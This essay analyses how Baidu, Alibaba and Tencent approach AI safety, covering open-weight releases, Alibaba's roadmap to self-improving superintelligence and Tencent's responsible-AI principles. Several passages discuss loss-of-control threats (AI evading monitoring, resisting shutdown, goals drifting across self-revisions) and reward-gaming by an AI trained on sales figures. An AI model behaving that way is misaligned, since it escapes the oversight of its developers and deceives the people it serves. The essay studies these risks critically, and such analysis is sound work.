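Openness also has safety benefits. Outsiders can study an open model's internal workings, look for hidden behaviour and publish the flaws they find, while users of a closed service see only the version the company chooses to run that day. Defenders can also use an open model without the risk that a company will cut off their access partway through an investigation. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the break-in of July 2026.

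The balance between the two sides depends on what other models are available. An attacker who can already download a better model gains nothing from a worse one. Li said that others would publish open models anyway. He didn't use this as a safety argument, but it would have been a reasonable one, and it probably held for ERNIE in 2023. The argument is weaker now. In November 2026, Baidu said its newest open model ranked second among open models worldwide on a web development leaderboard. Web development is very different from writing exploits, but a developer that wants to lead in open models cannot also assume that its releases give attackers nothing new.

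A company that publishes a model too soon cannot undo the release, whereas one that waits too long can still publish later, although defenders lose something in the meantime. This doesn't justify keeping every model closed, but it is a strong reason to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, and to do so with its refusals removed, since an attacker would use that version.

People in China were discussing open and closed models when Robin Li changed course. *Discussion on open-source and closed-source technology models in era of artificial intelligence* (Zheng and Li, 2025), published in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' bulletin in March, compared the strengths and weaknesses of the two approaches and listed AI regulation among its subjects. In July, *Open-Source AI* (2025), a research report on a Shanghai Jiao Tong University website, said that disputes over the value and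 risks of open AI had become fiercer and raised the question of how to deal with the safety risks.

### Did Li ever give a safety reason?

In the long quotations from his April 2024 speech, Robin Li talks about capability, cost, money and where startups should put their effort, but not about safety. The remark that openness reduces Meta's control over the security of Llama came from the reporter, Liu.

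Li comes closest to discussing safety in the September speech when he describes how AI will develop. At first it assists people, who check its output before anyone uses it. Later it becomes an agent that uses tools and evolves by itself, and finally an "AI worker" that completes jobs independently. The human check is meant to ensure that the output is good enough, and Li describes its disappearance as progress.

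On the February 2025 call, speakers mentioned safety in connection with robotaxis and a project for the State Grid power company, but never in connection with publishing weights. In Dubai that month, someone asked Li about the risks of AI, and he acknowledged concerns about the speed of the technology and the readiness of regulators before the conversation turned to robotaxis. World Governments Summit's *Baidu’s Robin Li discusses AI innovation, cost efficiency, next technological leap* (2025), the organiser's summary, reports his remarks on open models separately, and these concern adoption and innovation. The summary is weaker evidence than the two transcripts because it may leave things out.

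It is somewhat to Li's credit that he did not cite safety when he argued against open models in 2024. American companies often cited safety as a reason for keeping their models closed, and Li, who had called safety the highest principle of AI, could easily have made the same argument to protect his business. He gave his commercial reasons instead, so when those reasons changed, he had no safety objection to overcome.

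In the November 2025 interview, Li told Campbell that there should be guardrails, but that regulators should stay half a step behind the technology and watch how it evolves before writing the right rules. That may work for a chatbot or a robotaxi service, which a regulator can order off the market. It works badly for open weights, because regulators cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Li did not discuss this case. He said he was not convinced that there is such a thing as AGI, by which he meant one model better than anyone at everything. Somebody who doubts that such a model will exist has less reason to worry about publishing its weights, though Li did not make this connection himself.

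### The open ERNIE models in late 2026

Baidu has released some generations of ERNIE as open weights and kept others to itself.

| Model | Date | Access |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5, ten variants | 30 June 2025 | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| ERNIE 5.0 | November 2025 | No open release known |
| ERNIE 5.1 | May 2026 | No open release known |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base | 5 November 2026 | Open weights, separate licence terms |
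| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview | 11 November 2026 (paid access), 24 November (weights) | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |

ChinaTechNews called the release of Flash Base a "strategic reversal", and the press had described the February 2025 announcement the same way. The phrase makes sense only if Baidu had returned to closed models in between, which fits the lack of open weights for 5.0 and 5.1.

Flash Base and Flash Preview share an architecture but raise different safety issues. Baidu published Flash Base as it was after pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from text (here 33.5 trillion tokens). Developers normally teach refusals in later stages, so Flash Base should have none to remove. Any protection must come from what Baidu left out of the training data. In the introduction to *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), Baidu says it favoured material for abilities that are hard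 to add later, such as working with whole code repositories, and mentions no dangerous material that it excluded. Tencent, by contrast, said it had kept exploit development out of the data for Hy4.

TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026) reported that Flash Preview has been through the later stages of training, with extra training for coding, agents and office work. It may well refuse dangerous requests, but those refusals offer little protection because anyone can retrain Preview to remove them, or build on Flash Base without adding them.

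Baidu says it released Flash Base to spare developers the cost of pre-training, let them decide what to do with the model next, and give researchers a clean baseline for comparing training methods. With Preview, Baidu first sold access through its cloud platform and announced at the same time when it would release the weights, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】百度發布最新基礎模型文心5.5 Flash Preview* (2026).

Li does not seem to have explained the present policy. His statement in the results of 16 November does not mention open models. According to etnet, he said at Baidu World on 12 November that Baidu would keep developing more advanced models while optimising others for applications. He also presented two new application models that customers reach through Baidu's service. His last known account of why Baidu opens models is the November 2025 interview, in which he gave attention as the reason. That would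 fit with Baidu telling investors in August 2026 that it wanted to return to the top tier, but it doesn't explain why 5.0 and 5.1 stayed closed.

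## Alibaba: the roadmap to superintelligence

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called AGI inevitable in a speech at the Apsara conference in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025. Two months later, Baidu's Robin Li said he was not convinced that there is such a thing as AGI. Wu used AGI to mean a system with human-like general cognitive abilities. He expected AI to then advance to ASI, which he defined as intelligence that surpasses human cognition and can improve itself. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) has the full speech in English.

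### The three stages

Wu called the first stage the "emergence of intelligence", in which AI learns from humans. The internet had put nearly all human knowledge into digital text, and models trained on it learned to hold a conversation, understand what people want and reason through several steps. Wu said AI had gone from high-school to PhD level in about three years and had won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

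In the second stage, "autonomous action", AI assists humans. People set a goal, and the AI breaks it into parts, uses tools or makes new ones, and acts on software and physical devices. Wu said this was the stage "we are in today", though agents could so far handle only short, standard tasks. He thought progress within it depended mainly on coding, because an agent that writes and tests its own programs could work like a team of engineers and, in theory, solve problems of any complexity. He expected that agents and robots might one day outnumber people.

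The third stage is "self-iteration", in which AI surpasses humans. Wu said it requires two things, and the first is raw data from the physical world. AI has advanced fastest in writing, mathematics and coding, where the text itself is the raw material. In most other fields it has only people's summaries. A car company's chief executive plans next year's model from surveys and meetings, and an AI that has only the surveys can't do much better. Wu said an AI with all the data from the vehicles themselves could design a far better car than any human team.

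The second requirement is self-learning. Models would build their own training infrastructure, improve their data supply and upgrade their own architecture. They would also learn continuously, adjusting their parameters with every interaction. After countless rounds, Wu said, an early form of ASI would emerge, and technological progress would speed up beyond what people can imagine. This is recursive self-improvement, though he did not use that term in 2025.

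Wu's car example shows how AI might learn things that nobody knows. Data from a million vehicles can show which parts fail and how people brake, but somebody still has to find out what drivers want and will pay for, which the example leaves out. Wu also separated the second and third stages more sharply than his own description supports. An agent that can write any program can write training programs, so the coding ability he assigned to the second stage is most of what self-learning needs. Developers could enter the third stage without noticing.

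### What Alibaba planned to spend and build

Alibaba was investing 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in AI infrastructure over three years, and Wu said it would invest more. He expected Alibaba Cloud's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022, which he considered the start of generative AI. That is growth of about 26% a year. He also predicted that only five or six "super AI cloud" platforms might remain worldwide, because few companies could supply the computing power customers would want.

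Wu expected the world to invest more than $4 trillion in AI over the next five years, or $800 billion a year. Alibaba's plan comes to about $18 billion a year, roughly 2% of that, which is not much for a company that wants to be one of five or six survivors. This may be why he promised to invest more, although he did not say how much (Zhang, 2025, *Alibaba Ramps Up AI Investment, Sees AGI as Starting Point*). Alibaba's Hong Kong shares had risen 6.3% by late morning.

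Each stage of the roadmap would create demand for Alibaba's cloud. Second-stage agents would work around the clock, and Wu imagined that each person might have dozens or even hundreds of them, perhaps using the equivalent of 100 graphics processors. Third-stage models would train continuously. Much of the speech was about two "judgments" that follow from this. Wu said large models would become the next operating system, through which people and software reach computing power, and the super AI cloud would become the next computer. Customers would buy tokens as they now buy electricity.

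Alibaba gives many of its models away for the same reason. Wu said Alibaba had made Qwen open so that it could become the "Android" of the AI era, because open models would create more value and reach more uses than closed ones. By then Alibaba had released more than 300 Qwen models, which developers had downloaded over 600 million times and used to build more than 170,000 others. Google gives Android to phone makers and earns money from search and apps on the phones, and Alibaba similarly hopes to rent developers the computers on which they adapt and run Qwen.

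Google has more control over its users, however. A phone maker that wants Google's apps has to accept Google's terms, while a developer can download Qwen and run it on a competitor's cloud. Wu's answer was to design Alibaba's chips, network and models together so that Qwen runs most efficiently on Alibaba Cloud. Zhou Jingren, then the cloud unit's chief technology officer, similarly attributed Qwen's success to the whole system of technology around the models more than to any advance in AI alone. He was speaking to the state broadcaster CCTV, in an interview translated in Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation* (2026).

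On the day of the speech, Alibaba introduced Qwen3-Max, its largest model to date. Geopolitechs called it open-source, but Alibaba did not release the weights and offered the model only through its own services.

### What Wu said about safety

Geopolitechs' transcript of the speech does not contain the words "safety", "risk", "harm", "control", "alignment" or "regulation". Four passages come close to the subject of AI safety.

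Wu said that second-stage agents work with "human-defined goals". This describes how agents operate now, and he did not say who would define the goals in the third stage. He also said that using a model through a remote service does not protect privacy adequately, but he listed this with poor memory and slow responses as reasons to run models on every device. Finally, he said that future models would "correct biases" as they learned. He probably meant errors in general, and in any case the models would be correcting themselves.

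Wu was most direct near the end, when he asked how people would coexist with an intelligence beyond their own. He answered, "We are optimistic about the future," and then described programmers who give a single instruction in the evening and have a working system by morning. That example is about what people will be able to get done and doesn't answer his question about coexistence.

The shorter English version that the writer afraw published in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025) omits all four passages. Wu's argument is intact without them, so they can't have contributed much to it.

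Wu did not mention misuse, though a "super scientist" that can invent medicines could presumably invent poisons too. He also did not discuss agents that make mistakes with physical devices, or who could stop a model that was rewriting itself. He said AGI would free people from 80% of routine work, which Zhang's report changed to up to 80% of existing jobs, a much more alarming claim. Wu offered the reassurance that every technological revolution has created new demands. That has been true so far, but in each earlier case people remained better than the machines at something, and Wu defines the third stage as one in which AI surpasses people.

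Wu's speech mentioned interstellar travel but not safety. His audience of customers and developers may partly explain the omission, and the Qwen team has published models that screen for harmful content, so the speech alone does not show that Alibaba does nothing about safety.

### What a safety argument for the third stage would need

According to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 describes three abilities that could lead to loss of control: evading monitoring, pursuing long-term plans and resisting shutdown. It finds that current systems do not have these abilities to a dangerous degree, and that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. The easiest way to argue that an AI is safe is therefore to show that it lacks these abilities. Wu cannot easily make this argument about the third stage. He wants agents that handle long, complex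 missions and surpass human intelligence, so they would certainly plan, and it would be surprising if they could not also evade monitoring. He would need to show that they would not want to escape human control or that people could stop them if they tried.

Take the AI's goals first. A developer normally tests a finished model and then releases that same model. In Wu's third stage the model keeps changing, so a test result soon describes a version that no longer exists. To rely on the result, the developer needs two things: evidence that the first version pursues what people want, and a reason to believe that each version passes those goals on to the next. Suppose each revision fails to pass them on with probability *ε*, independently of the others. The probability that the goals survive *n* revisions is

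*P* = (1 − *ε*)^*n*.

In 2026 Alibaba reported a run of 33 cycles. If *ε*, the chance that a revision fails to preserve the goals, were 1%, the goals would have a 72% chance of surviving 33 revisions. If *ε* were 0.1%, they would have a 97% chance of surviving 33 revisions and a 37% chance of surviving a thousand. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured *ε* and the failures may not be independent. A model that understands its own goals might protect them from accidental change, which would help if the goals were right but make things much worse if they were wrong.

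Testing can lower the risk. If developers catch nine out of ten failures and undo them, an *ε* of 1% falls to 0.1%. So the argument depends heavily on how well the tests work once the model is more capable than the people who wrote them. They might still work in some fields, because it is usually easier to check a proof than to find one, and engineers have reliable software for checking chip designs. It is much harder to check whether a plan for running a company is sound, or whether an AI has described its own intentions honestly.

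The developer would also have to show that the feedback measures the right thing. Wu said models would improve through real-world feedback, which in a business might mean sales or completed tasks. An AI trained on sales learns whatever raises them, including tricks that customers would object to if they knew about them.

People could plausibly stop the process inside Alibaba's data centres, where engineers can keep earlier versions and go back to them. But Wu also expected models to run on all kinds of devices and update their own parameters there, and he wanted Qwen to be open. Alibaba could not halt or restore a copy on somebody else's computer, so an argument that the third stage is safe in the cloud would not cover the "Android" half of his strategy. Alibaba would also need to address misuse, because even an AI that stayed under control would be controlled by whoever ran it.

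Wu's own argument, as far as he made one, was that ASI would amplify the human mind as electricity amplified human muscle. Electricity has no goals and does not redesign the systems that generate it, so the analogy assumes that ASI would be a tool that does what its user wants, which Wu needed to prove.

The best defence of Wu is that nobody can write a detailed safety argument for a system nobody has designed. If the third stage is decades away, it makes sense to build the second and learn from it. That was a reasonable position in September 2025, and Wu came close to stating it six weeks later.

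### From Wuzhen to the 2026 Apsara conference

On 7 November 2025 Wu spoke at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, a state-backed event. *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (Zhang, 2025) contains an edited transcript. Wu described the same three stages more cautiously. He now called the second a transition towards AGI, said the world was at "its very beginning", and added that ASI "remains far in the future". Zhang writes in the introduction that Wu called AGI a present reality, which goes beyond what Wu said.

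Wu closed by hoping for an "open, collaborative, secure, and inclusive" future. He had spent much of the speech on inclusion, for example AI products for elderly and disabled people, but he said nothing more about security. It is hard to tell whether he had become less sure about ASI or was adapting to an audience of officials. He cited the government's target of a smart economy by 2035 and said ten years would be enough to reach it.

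Wu showed none of this caution at the next Apsara conference, on 22 September 2026. He said machines currently did less than 3% as much thinking as humans and would eventually do 1,000 times as much, or 99.9% of all thinking, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026). Wu does not seem to have explained how he measured thinking. He compared today's coding assistants to the electric lamps of 1882, when Edison opened his Pearl Street power station and people had not yet thought of air conditioning.

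Wu again said that the path to ASI was becoming clearer, in almost the same words he had used a year before. This time Alibaba also planned to train Qwen models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to 澎湃新闻's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型* (2026). JawaPos' *Alibaba Bangun Ekosistem AI dari Cip hingga Pusat Data untuk Kejar Superinteligensi* (2026) put the company's current flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, at 2.4 trillion. According to 李 (2026), in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, Wu also said the route to ASI was recursive self-improvement, in which the model finds its weaknesses from real feedback, designs experiments, builds the data and judges the results.

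Alibaba had already tried having a model improve itself. Li reported that Qwen3.8-Max completed 33 cycles of improvement over more than a month with "zero participation" by humans. It set up its own training process, created data and traced its own faults. Its score on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests of ability, rose from 40 to 45. In a second experiment, the model adapted software to run a new Qwen design on a chip it had never encountered, which increased output by 96%. In a third, it spent more than 60 hours on a chip component and made it 42% smaller.

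The five points did not come from self-improvement alone, because Alibaba also used other post-training techniques on the updated Qwen3.8-Max. People chose the task, the starting model and presumably when to stop. Wu's third stage also requires raw data from the physical world, which the 33 cycles did not use. Rankings of the model differ, with 李 placing it ahead of every other Chinese model and JawaPos, citing the South China Morning Post, placing it second.

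Even so, ten months after Wu placed what he called the final stage far in the future, Alibaba had started on it. When it described the runs, Alibaba gave no limits on what the model could change and did not say whether anyone had checked that the model still refused dangerous requests afterwards. A developer could run such checks after each cycle with few resources. Alibaba may have done so, but the 2025 defence that there was nothing yet to examine no longer holds.

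Wu said machine intelligence would not replace human intelligence, and that people should leave the heavy tasks to machines and keep time, creativity and the enjoyment of beauty for themselves. According to 联合早报's *阿里CEO：未来机器会承担99.9%的思考工作* (2026), he pointed out that painters did not disappear when the camera arrived, but stopped competing on likeness and invented Impressionism. "The more powerful AI becomes, the more powerful humans become," he said. That holds as long as people still make the decisions, but Wu expected machines to do nearly all thinking, which includes deciding.

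Wu also said that AI should align with human culture, aesthetics and values. He was talking about models that understand voices, images and gestures, so he probably meant that they should seem natural to their users. In discussions of loss of control, by contrast, "alignment" means that an AI pursues the goals its makers intend.

Press accounts of the speech contain no remark by Wu on loss of control or misuse. Ten days earlier, Dario Amodei had called for slower progress in frontier AI, and 聯合新聞網's *與輝達競爭！阿里發布號稱性能最強AI晶片「真武V900」* (2026) contrasted that appeal with Alibaba's expansion. The only constraint Wu mentioned was a shortage of data centre supplies, which he said was slowing Alibaba Cloud's growth.

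Wu's new target was more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032. This matches the old tenfold target if Alibaba Cloud was running about 2 gigawatts in 2022, and exceeds it if Alibaba Cloud was running less. Alibaba does not seem to have published the 2022 figure.

### Joe Tsai, Jack Ma, Wang Jian and the Qwen team

Alibaba's other well-known figures have mostly talked about different risks. Joe Tsai, the chairman, seems to have worried most about unprofitable AI, as Robin Li did. In March 2025 he told an HSBC summit in Hong Kong that he saw the beginnings of a bubble in data centres, because some developers were raising money to build them before they had customers. Alibaba had announced its 380 billion yuan plan a month earlier. At Apsara in 2026 he said that AI had to move from technological breakthroughs to creating value.

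Jack Ma, the founder, no longer runs Alibaba. In a debate with Elon Musk in Shanghai in August 2019, he said he did not regard AI as a threat.

Wang Jian founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou. Of the three, he has made the criticism most relevant to Wu's plan, though he did not aim it at Wu. On 10 September 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that he sometimes felt guilty as a technologist. He said carbon emissions had climbed steeply since about 1950, when technology advanced fastest, and blamed technology for making it easy to consume natural resources on a large scale. He cited a United Nations report that the world had met only about 15% of its sustainable development goals and had gone badly backwards on another 15%. 凤凰网's *阿里云创始人王坚：AI圈集体跑偏了* (2026) has the text.

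Wang wanted AI to manage whole cities so that they could develop with a tenth of the resources, and said all new technology now had to cut emissions without using too much of nature. Twelve days later Wu announced the 20 gigawatts. Both could be right if AI saves more energy elsewhere than its data centres use, but neither gave figures for that.

The people who build Qwen speak for Alibaba more directly, and the team has changed. Lin Junyang's departure in March 2026 did not visibly slow the roadmap. Liu Dayiheng presented the plans for Qwen 4, 4.5 and 5 at Apsara and highlighted progress in self-improvement, according to JawaPos. Lin can no longer act at Alibaba on any views he had about the risks of the third stage.

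Alibaba also has a technology ethics committee, set up in 2022, more than a year before Baidu's. Self-improvement would be an obvious subject for it, but Wu did not mention the committee in either of his 2025 speeches. Alibaba does not seem to have said publicly whether the committee reviewed the 33 cycles or could have stopped them.

### Did Wu mean it?

The case that he did starts with his character and the company's recent past. Wu, one of Alibaba's founders, was known for saying little in public. After Jack Ma criticised Chinese regulators in 2020, the authorities cancelled the stock-market listing of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and, as afraw recounts, the company stopped making grand predictions. Chinese executives preferred to talk about serving industry. Wu's speech about machines that surpass humanity broke with that habit, and afraw, who watched it, called it the first serious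 promotion of ASI by a major Chinese technology company.

Wu also didn't need ASI to sell computing power, since the agents in the second stage of his roadmap would have been enough. Baidu sells cloud services even though its chief executive doubts that AGI exists. Wu has also continued to pursue ASI. In 2024 he spoke of AI "taking over the digital world and transforming the physical one" but had no roadmap, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025). A year after presenting one, he had put the model team under his own control and reported a first attempt at AI self-improvement.

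There is at least as much evidence for the commercial reading. Every stage of the roadmap increases demand for what Alibaba Cloud sells, and in 2026 Wu said that demand for tokens was almost unlimited. *Alibaba Cloud's Path To AI Native*, the analyst firm Forrester's account of the 2025 conference, treated ASI as a possibly distant goal and the cloud as the practical plan. In July 2026 Li Feifei, Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer (not the Stanford researcher of the same name), predicted that customers would soon pay agents for results instead of subscribing to software. In *阿里云WAIC论坛*, 赵 understood the company to be saying at that event that agents were becoming the cloud's most important users.

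*阿里吴泳铭：未来机器思考总量将达到人类的1000倍以上* (杨, 2026) interprets the 2026 speech as a signal that Alibaba would accept lower profits now for a higher valuation later. The company had raised about $10.2 billion by selling shares in August and was planning to list its chip subsidiary, T-Head, according to Bloomberg reports that 聯合新聞網 relayed. A forecast that machine thinking will grow tens of thousands of times over is useful to a company seeking money from investors.

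Alibaba's spending doesn't establish that Wu believes in ASI. The company would build data centres and bigger models anyway, because they pay off even if customers only want better coding assistants. The self-improvement runs are slightly better evidence of his belief, but they also gave Alibaba a higher score to advertise.

Wu's silence about danger fits the commercial reading a little better, because someone who truly expects machines to rewrite themselves has good reason to ask what happens if they do it badly, while a salesman has no reason to raise the subject. But Wu may be an optimist, as he said he was, and as many sincere believers in ASI have been. He probably believes in ASI and also finds it good for business. A published rule for when Alibaba would halt a self-improvement run would be strong evidence of sincerity, because it would constrain the company, do little to sell cloud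 services, and be needed only if Wu expected the runs to succeed.

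## Tencent: Pony Ma's warning, the published principles and the AGI goal

Pony Ma wrote in 2023 that the new wave of AI-led technology might lift human well-being to a new stage, but "could also inflict huge pain" through radical change. Neither Robin Li nor Eddie Wu appears to have described the danger so bluntly. Tencent has since published five principles for responsible AI and hired a chief scientist who wants to build an organisation for AGI. The principles partly reflect Ma's warning, but it is hard to find any sign of it in what Tencent says about AGI.

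### The "huge pain" sentence

The sentence comes from Ma's preface to the second annual report on Tencent's "sustainable social value" programme, which covers its public-interest projects. Dao Insights quoted it in English in *Tencent chief warns of "huge pain" ahead as AI advances*. The article can be dated to August 2023 because it says China's internet regulator had finalised its AI rules the month before.

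Ma did not name the harm in the words quoted. He associated the pain with "the process of radical change", which fits lost jobs and ruined industries better than a machine that escapes control, though this reading rests on one translated sentence with a gap in the middle. Dao Insights, not Ma, compared his worry with the regulator's concerns about mental health, business competition and national security. Ma's remedy was also broad. He wanted technology to be "people-centred" and called for consensus, collaboration and action.

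Tencent was behind Baidu, so it had little to lose from Ma's warning. Baidu already had its chatbot, while Tencent was still testing Hunyuan inside its cloud, games and advertising businesses. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, had said in March that the company would "try to do it right rather than do it in a rush". But Ma had already been warning about AI for five years, so this warning was not just an excuse for being late.

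### Ma's warnings from 2018 to 2026

On 17 September 2018 Ma told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI would bring unprecedented challenges. *Tencent's Pony Ma Calls For New AI Safeguards at Global Industry Forum* (Xu, 2018) reports that he gave examples of misuse already happening in China, where criminals were using AI to spread computer viruses more discreetly and to target online fraud at particular people. Tencent's customers were among the likely victims. Ma wanted new security methods and said that companies and countries could not explore AI blindly.

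In Shanghai, Ma also asked the industry whether AI would be known, controlled, available and reliable (Zhang, 2018, *Business leaders have their say on AI*). These four questions became Tencent's first AI principles. Jason Si, dean of Tencent Research Institute, the company's in-house think tank, translated them into English as available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. The initials, ARCC, are meant to sound like "ark", because Si thought AI needed an ethical ark, as human civilisation had needed Noah's.

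In March 2019 Ma joined Robin Li in asking the government for ethical rules. They thought driverless cars, gene editing and data privacy needed them most, according to the South China Morning Post's *China wants to make its own rules for AI ethics*.

Tencent is better known for its slogan, "Tech for good", which is slightly newer than the four principles. It adopted the slogan in 2019 for its 21st anniversary, according to South China Morning Post's *Tencent boss Pony Ma promotes 'tech for good' at Shanghai AI conference*. Ma (2023), in *Pony Ma*, an extract from an article he wrote that March, explained the slogan through the death of an employee who had collapsed on a morning jog. The death made him think about how to find first-aiders and equipment quickly, and he and some colleagues came up with a digital emergency service. Most of what Tencent files under the slogan is a good use of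 technology like this one. But the slogan is about using technology well, which doesn't settle whether a model is dangerous in other hands. For example, somebody could retrain the Hunyuan model behind a service for the elderly to defraud them.

Ma came closest to describing a working control in his chairman's message for the 2023 environmental, social and governance (ESG) report. He said that technical and business teams make a "for good" decision about what to do and what not to do before they commit resources (Tencent, 2024). A check at that point could stop a project before anyone has put money into it or become attached to it. In that passage, Ma didn't say who makes the decision or give an example of a project that failed the check.

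Ma's latest preface, in Tencent's *腾讯可持续社会价值报告 2025*, came out in mid-2026. He now thinks AGI is near and calls the period before it arrives a precious time for companies, society and individuals to prepare and explore. He gives no date and no definition beyond the Chinese term for general AI. He calls safety an "invisible infrastructure" and writes that the risks of AI are often hidden in bias, algorithms or misuse. He compares Tencent's precautions to a road that needs guardrails and signs as well as a firm surface. The phrase "huge pain" no longer appears, though he does write that people should not be sacrificed to technology's headlong rush.

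Ma lists "safe and controllable" among the qualities Tencent values in AI, but loss of control is not one of the risks he describes. Martin Lau's preface to the same report explains better how AI could do harm on a large scale. He argues that a badly aimed charity project used to reach a limited number of people, whereas AI repeats a mistaken definition of the problem wherever a platform deploys it, and more efficient technology spreads the error faster. Lau wants the people affected to take part in the design and humans to keep deciding what matters most. He was writing about schools, donations and earthquake warnings, but his argument applies at least as well to a model that Tencent installs throughout WeChat.

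### The Responsible AI Principles, clause by clause

Tencent formalised its present principles in 2025 and published them on 9 April 2026. Its *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2025* (2026) lists the formalisation among the year's achievements. The publication date is that of the ESG report, where Tencent's social value report says the principles were formally released. Tencent had already claimed to uphold "responsible AI principles" in its ESG report of April 2025, which also said it had recently signed an industry pledge, the AI Safety Commitments. It may have meant the four principles of 2018.

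The new text has five clauses. A safety commitment can bind a company if it specifies a threshold, a test, a person responsible or a consequence, and preferably all four.

Tencent begins with the belief that AI should always serve humanity. Almost any product serves somebody, so an outsider would struggle to show that Tencent had breached this principle. It also gives no guidance when people's interests conflict.

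The company then says it keeps refining its framework for governing AI risk and effectively manages four "critical areas": privacy, data security, algorithmic fairness and the prevention of misuse. The first three are everyday concerns for an internet company. Misuse would include help with cyberattacks or weapons. Loss of control is not listed, but Tencent introduces the four areas with the word "including", so there may be others. Tencent gives no measure of "effective", so nobody can judge how well it manages these risks.

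Tencent is most specific about how it responds to danger. It says it has set up a mechanism for identifying and responding to risks during research and development, deployment and operation, and that it sets "safety red lines". It does not say where any of these lines lie. To check one, an outsider would need to know which ability it concerns, how Tencent measures that ability and what Tencent does when a model crosses the line. For instance, a company could promise to withhold the weights of any model that, with its refusals removed, could break into more than a stated share of test systems. Tencent promises to handle hazards "effectively", which could mean anything from cancelling a model to adding a warning.

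The red lines are even vaguer in the Chinese version, which uses the word *anquan* throughout the clause. Tencent's English version translates it as "safety" in "safety red lines" and as "security" in "security hazards" a few words later. The red lines might therefore concern banned content, leaked data or dangerous abilities.

The mechanism also works less well for open models than for Tencent's own chatbot, Yuanbao. Tencent cannot observe a downloaded model in operation, so it would have to apply any red line before release.

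Tencent also promises to tell users what its AI can and cannot do, with clear explanations or labels. This is the easiest clause to check, because anyone can open a Tencent product and look. Part of it repeats an existing duty, since Chinese law already required labels. The clause is also meant to give users reasonable expectations, which is different from telling the public that a model has acquired a dangerous skill.

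Finally, Tencent says it contributes to technical standards and works with others on responsible AI. Outsiders can verify that it sits on a standards committee, but the clause does not commit Tencent to meeting the standards it helps to write.

None of the clauses names a person or a body. In the social value report, Tencent says that developers must take "first responsibility" for the character of AI, but this refers to developers in general. The company may well have detailed internal rules behind the five sentences, as companies usually do. Published principles are normally short, but these could have included at least one red line without becoming much longer.

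### What the 2018 principles covered

The 2018 principles were also general, but in Tencent Research Institute's explanation they went further on several points that matter for frontier risk.

| Subject | Principles of 2018 | Principles published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Rigorous testing and validation | Not mentioned |
| AGI and ASI | Must serve the interests of humanity | Not mentioned |
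| Human control | "Effective control by humans" | AI should "always serve humanity" |
| Limits on use | Define the boundary of AI's application | "Safety red lines", not specified |
| Explanation | Audits of algorithms, explanations of AI decisions | Explanations or labels about limits |
| Emergencies | Appropriate measures against risk | A response mechanism from research to operation |

In 2018 the institute invoked the precautionary principle for an AGI or ASI that "may appear in the future". By 2026 Ma considered AGI close, and Tencent's principles no longer mentioned it. Tencent does not seem to have explained the change. The most likely reason is that the new text accompanies a report for investors, who ask about privacy and bias more often than about superintelligence.

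The older principles were hardly an obstacle to building AGI either. The World Economic Forum's *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI* (2019), an essay on Ma's framework, says under "controllable" that humans must always be in charge, but that worries about AGI wiping out humanity should not stop us from pursuing a better future with new technology. Robin Li would agree, but unlike his argument, the essay also requires the benefits of AI to substantially outweigh the potential risks, with precautions against the foreseeable ones.

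The institute worded the condition differently, wanting the benefits to outweigh the "controllable" risks. Taken literally, this would leave out the uncontrollable risks, which matter most for AGI, but it is probably just loose English. Either version would require somebody at Tencent to estimate the benefits and risks before a major project, and neither version specifies who.

### Dowson Tong and Yao Shunyu on AGI

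Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, played down AGI at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He said people tend to think of AI as "one big super system" and call it AGI, but there are many types of model for different purposes. TechIntelPro's *Tencent Cloud CEO at Davos* (2026), a reworked company release, reports that he wanted Tencent's tools to work with any model so that customers could choose. That approach suits a cloud business such as Tencent's or Baidu's.

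On 5 June, at a Tencent Cloud conference in Beijing, Tong interviewed Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist. Yao said the most important thing was to establish a "long-term, AGI-based organization in China". The quotation comes from a machine-translated transcript in Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent's AI Journey* (2026), and the podcast's host discloses a recent consulting relationship with Tencent. Zheng and Liao, in *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a 'Long-Term Game'*, reported the remark as a statement about what China needs. Yao seems to have meant Tencent, because he later refers to "our organization" in the transcript.

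Yao described the organisation as a triangle. The first corner is the foundation, training models properly, which takes resources and the right way of working. The second is products that create value for people. The third is the frontier, the search for new research methods, which he said China was not doing enough of. He had joined Tencent partly for its products, which give a model information about what users are doing, but mainly for its culture. He found its leaders honest about what was going badly, and said the company relied more on trust than on metrics.

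Yao did not define AGI in the talk, but Zheng and Liao defined it in their report as AI that can match or exceed human capabilities in nearly all areas. Yao's account of how models improve shows what he was aiming at. He said developers used to build one system for translation and another for Go, but training a large model now gives them a "universal hammer". Even a good coding assistant needs data from conversation, search and reasoning, because abilities learned in one field carry over to others. Work on Yuanbao had taught Hunyuan to chat and search, and Tencent could reuse those abilities in its office agent, WorkBuddy.

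This is nearly the opposite of Tong's view at Davos. If skills carry over, a company should put its effort into one general model and train it on everything, and specialised models will tend to fall behind. Tong could reply that customers care about price and how well a model fits their work. Yao partly agreed. He said that a small, reliable model that rivalled larger ones would be very valuable in China, and he expected AI to become more diverse, with new work on images, sound and robots. He also argued against the idea that a single winner would take everything.

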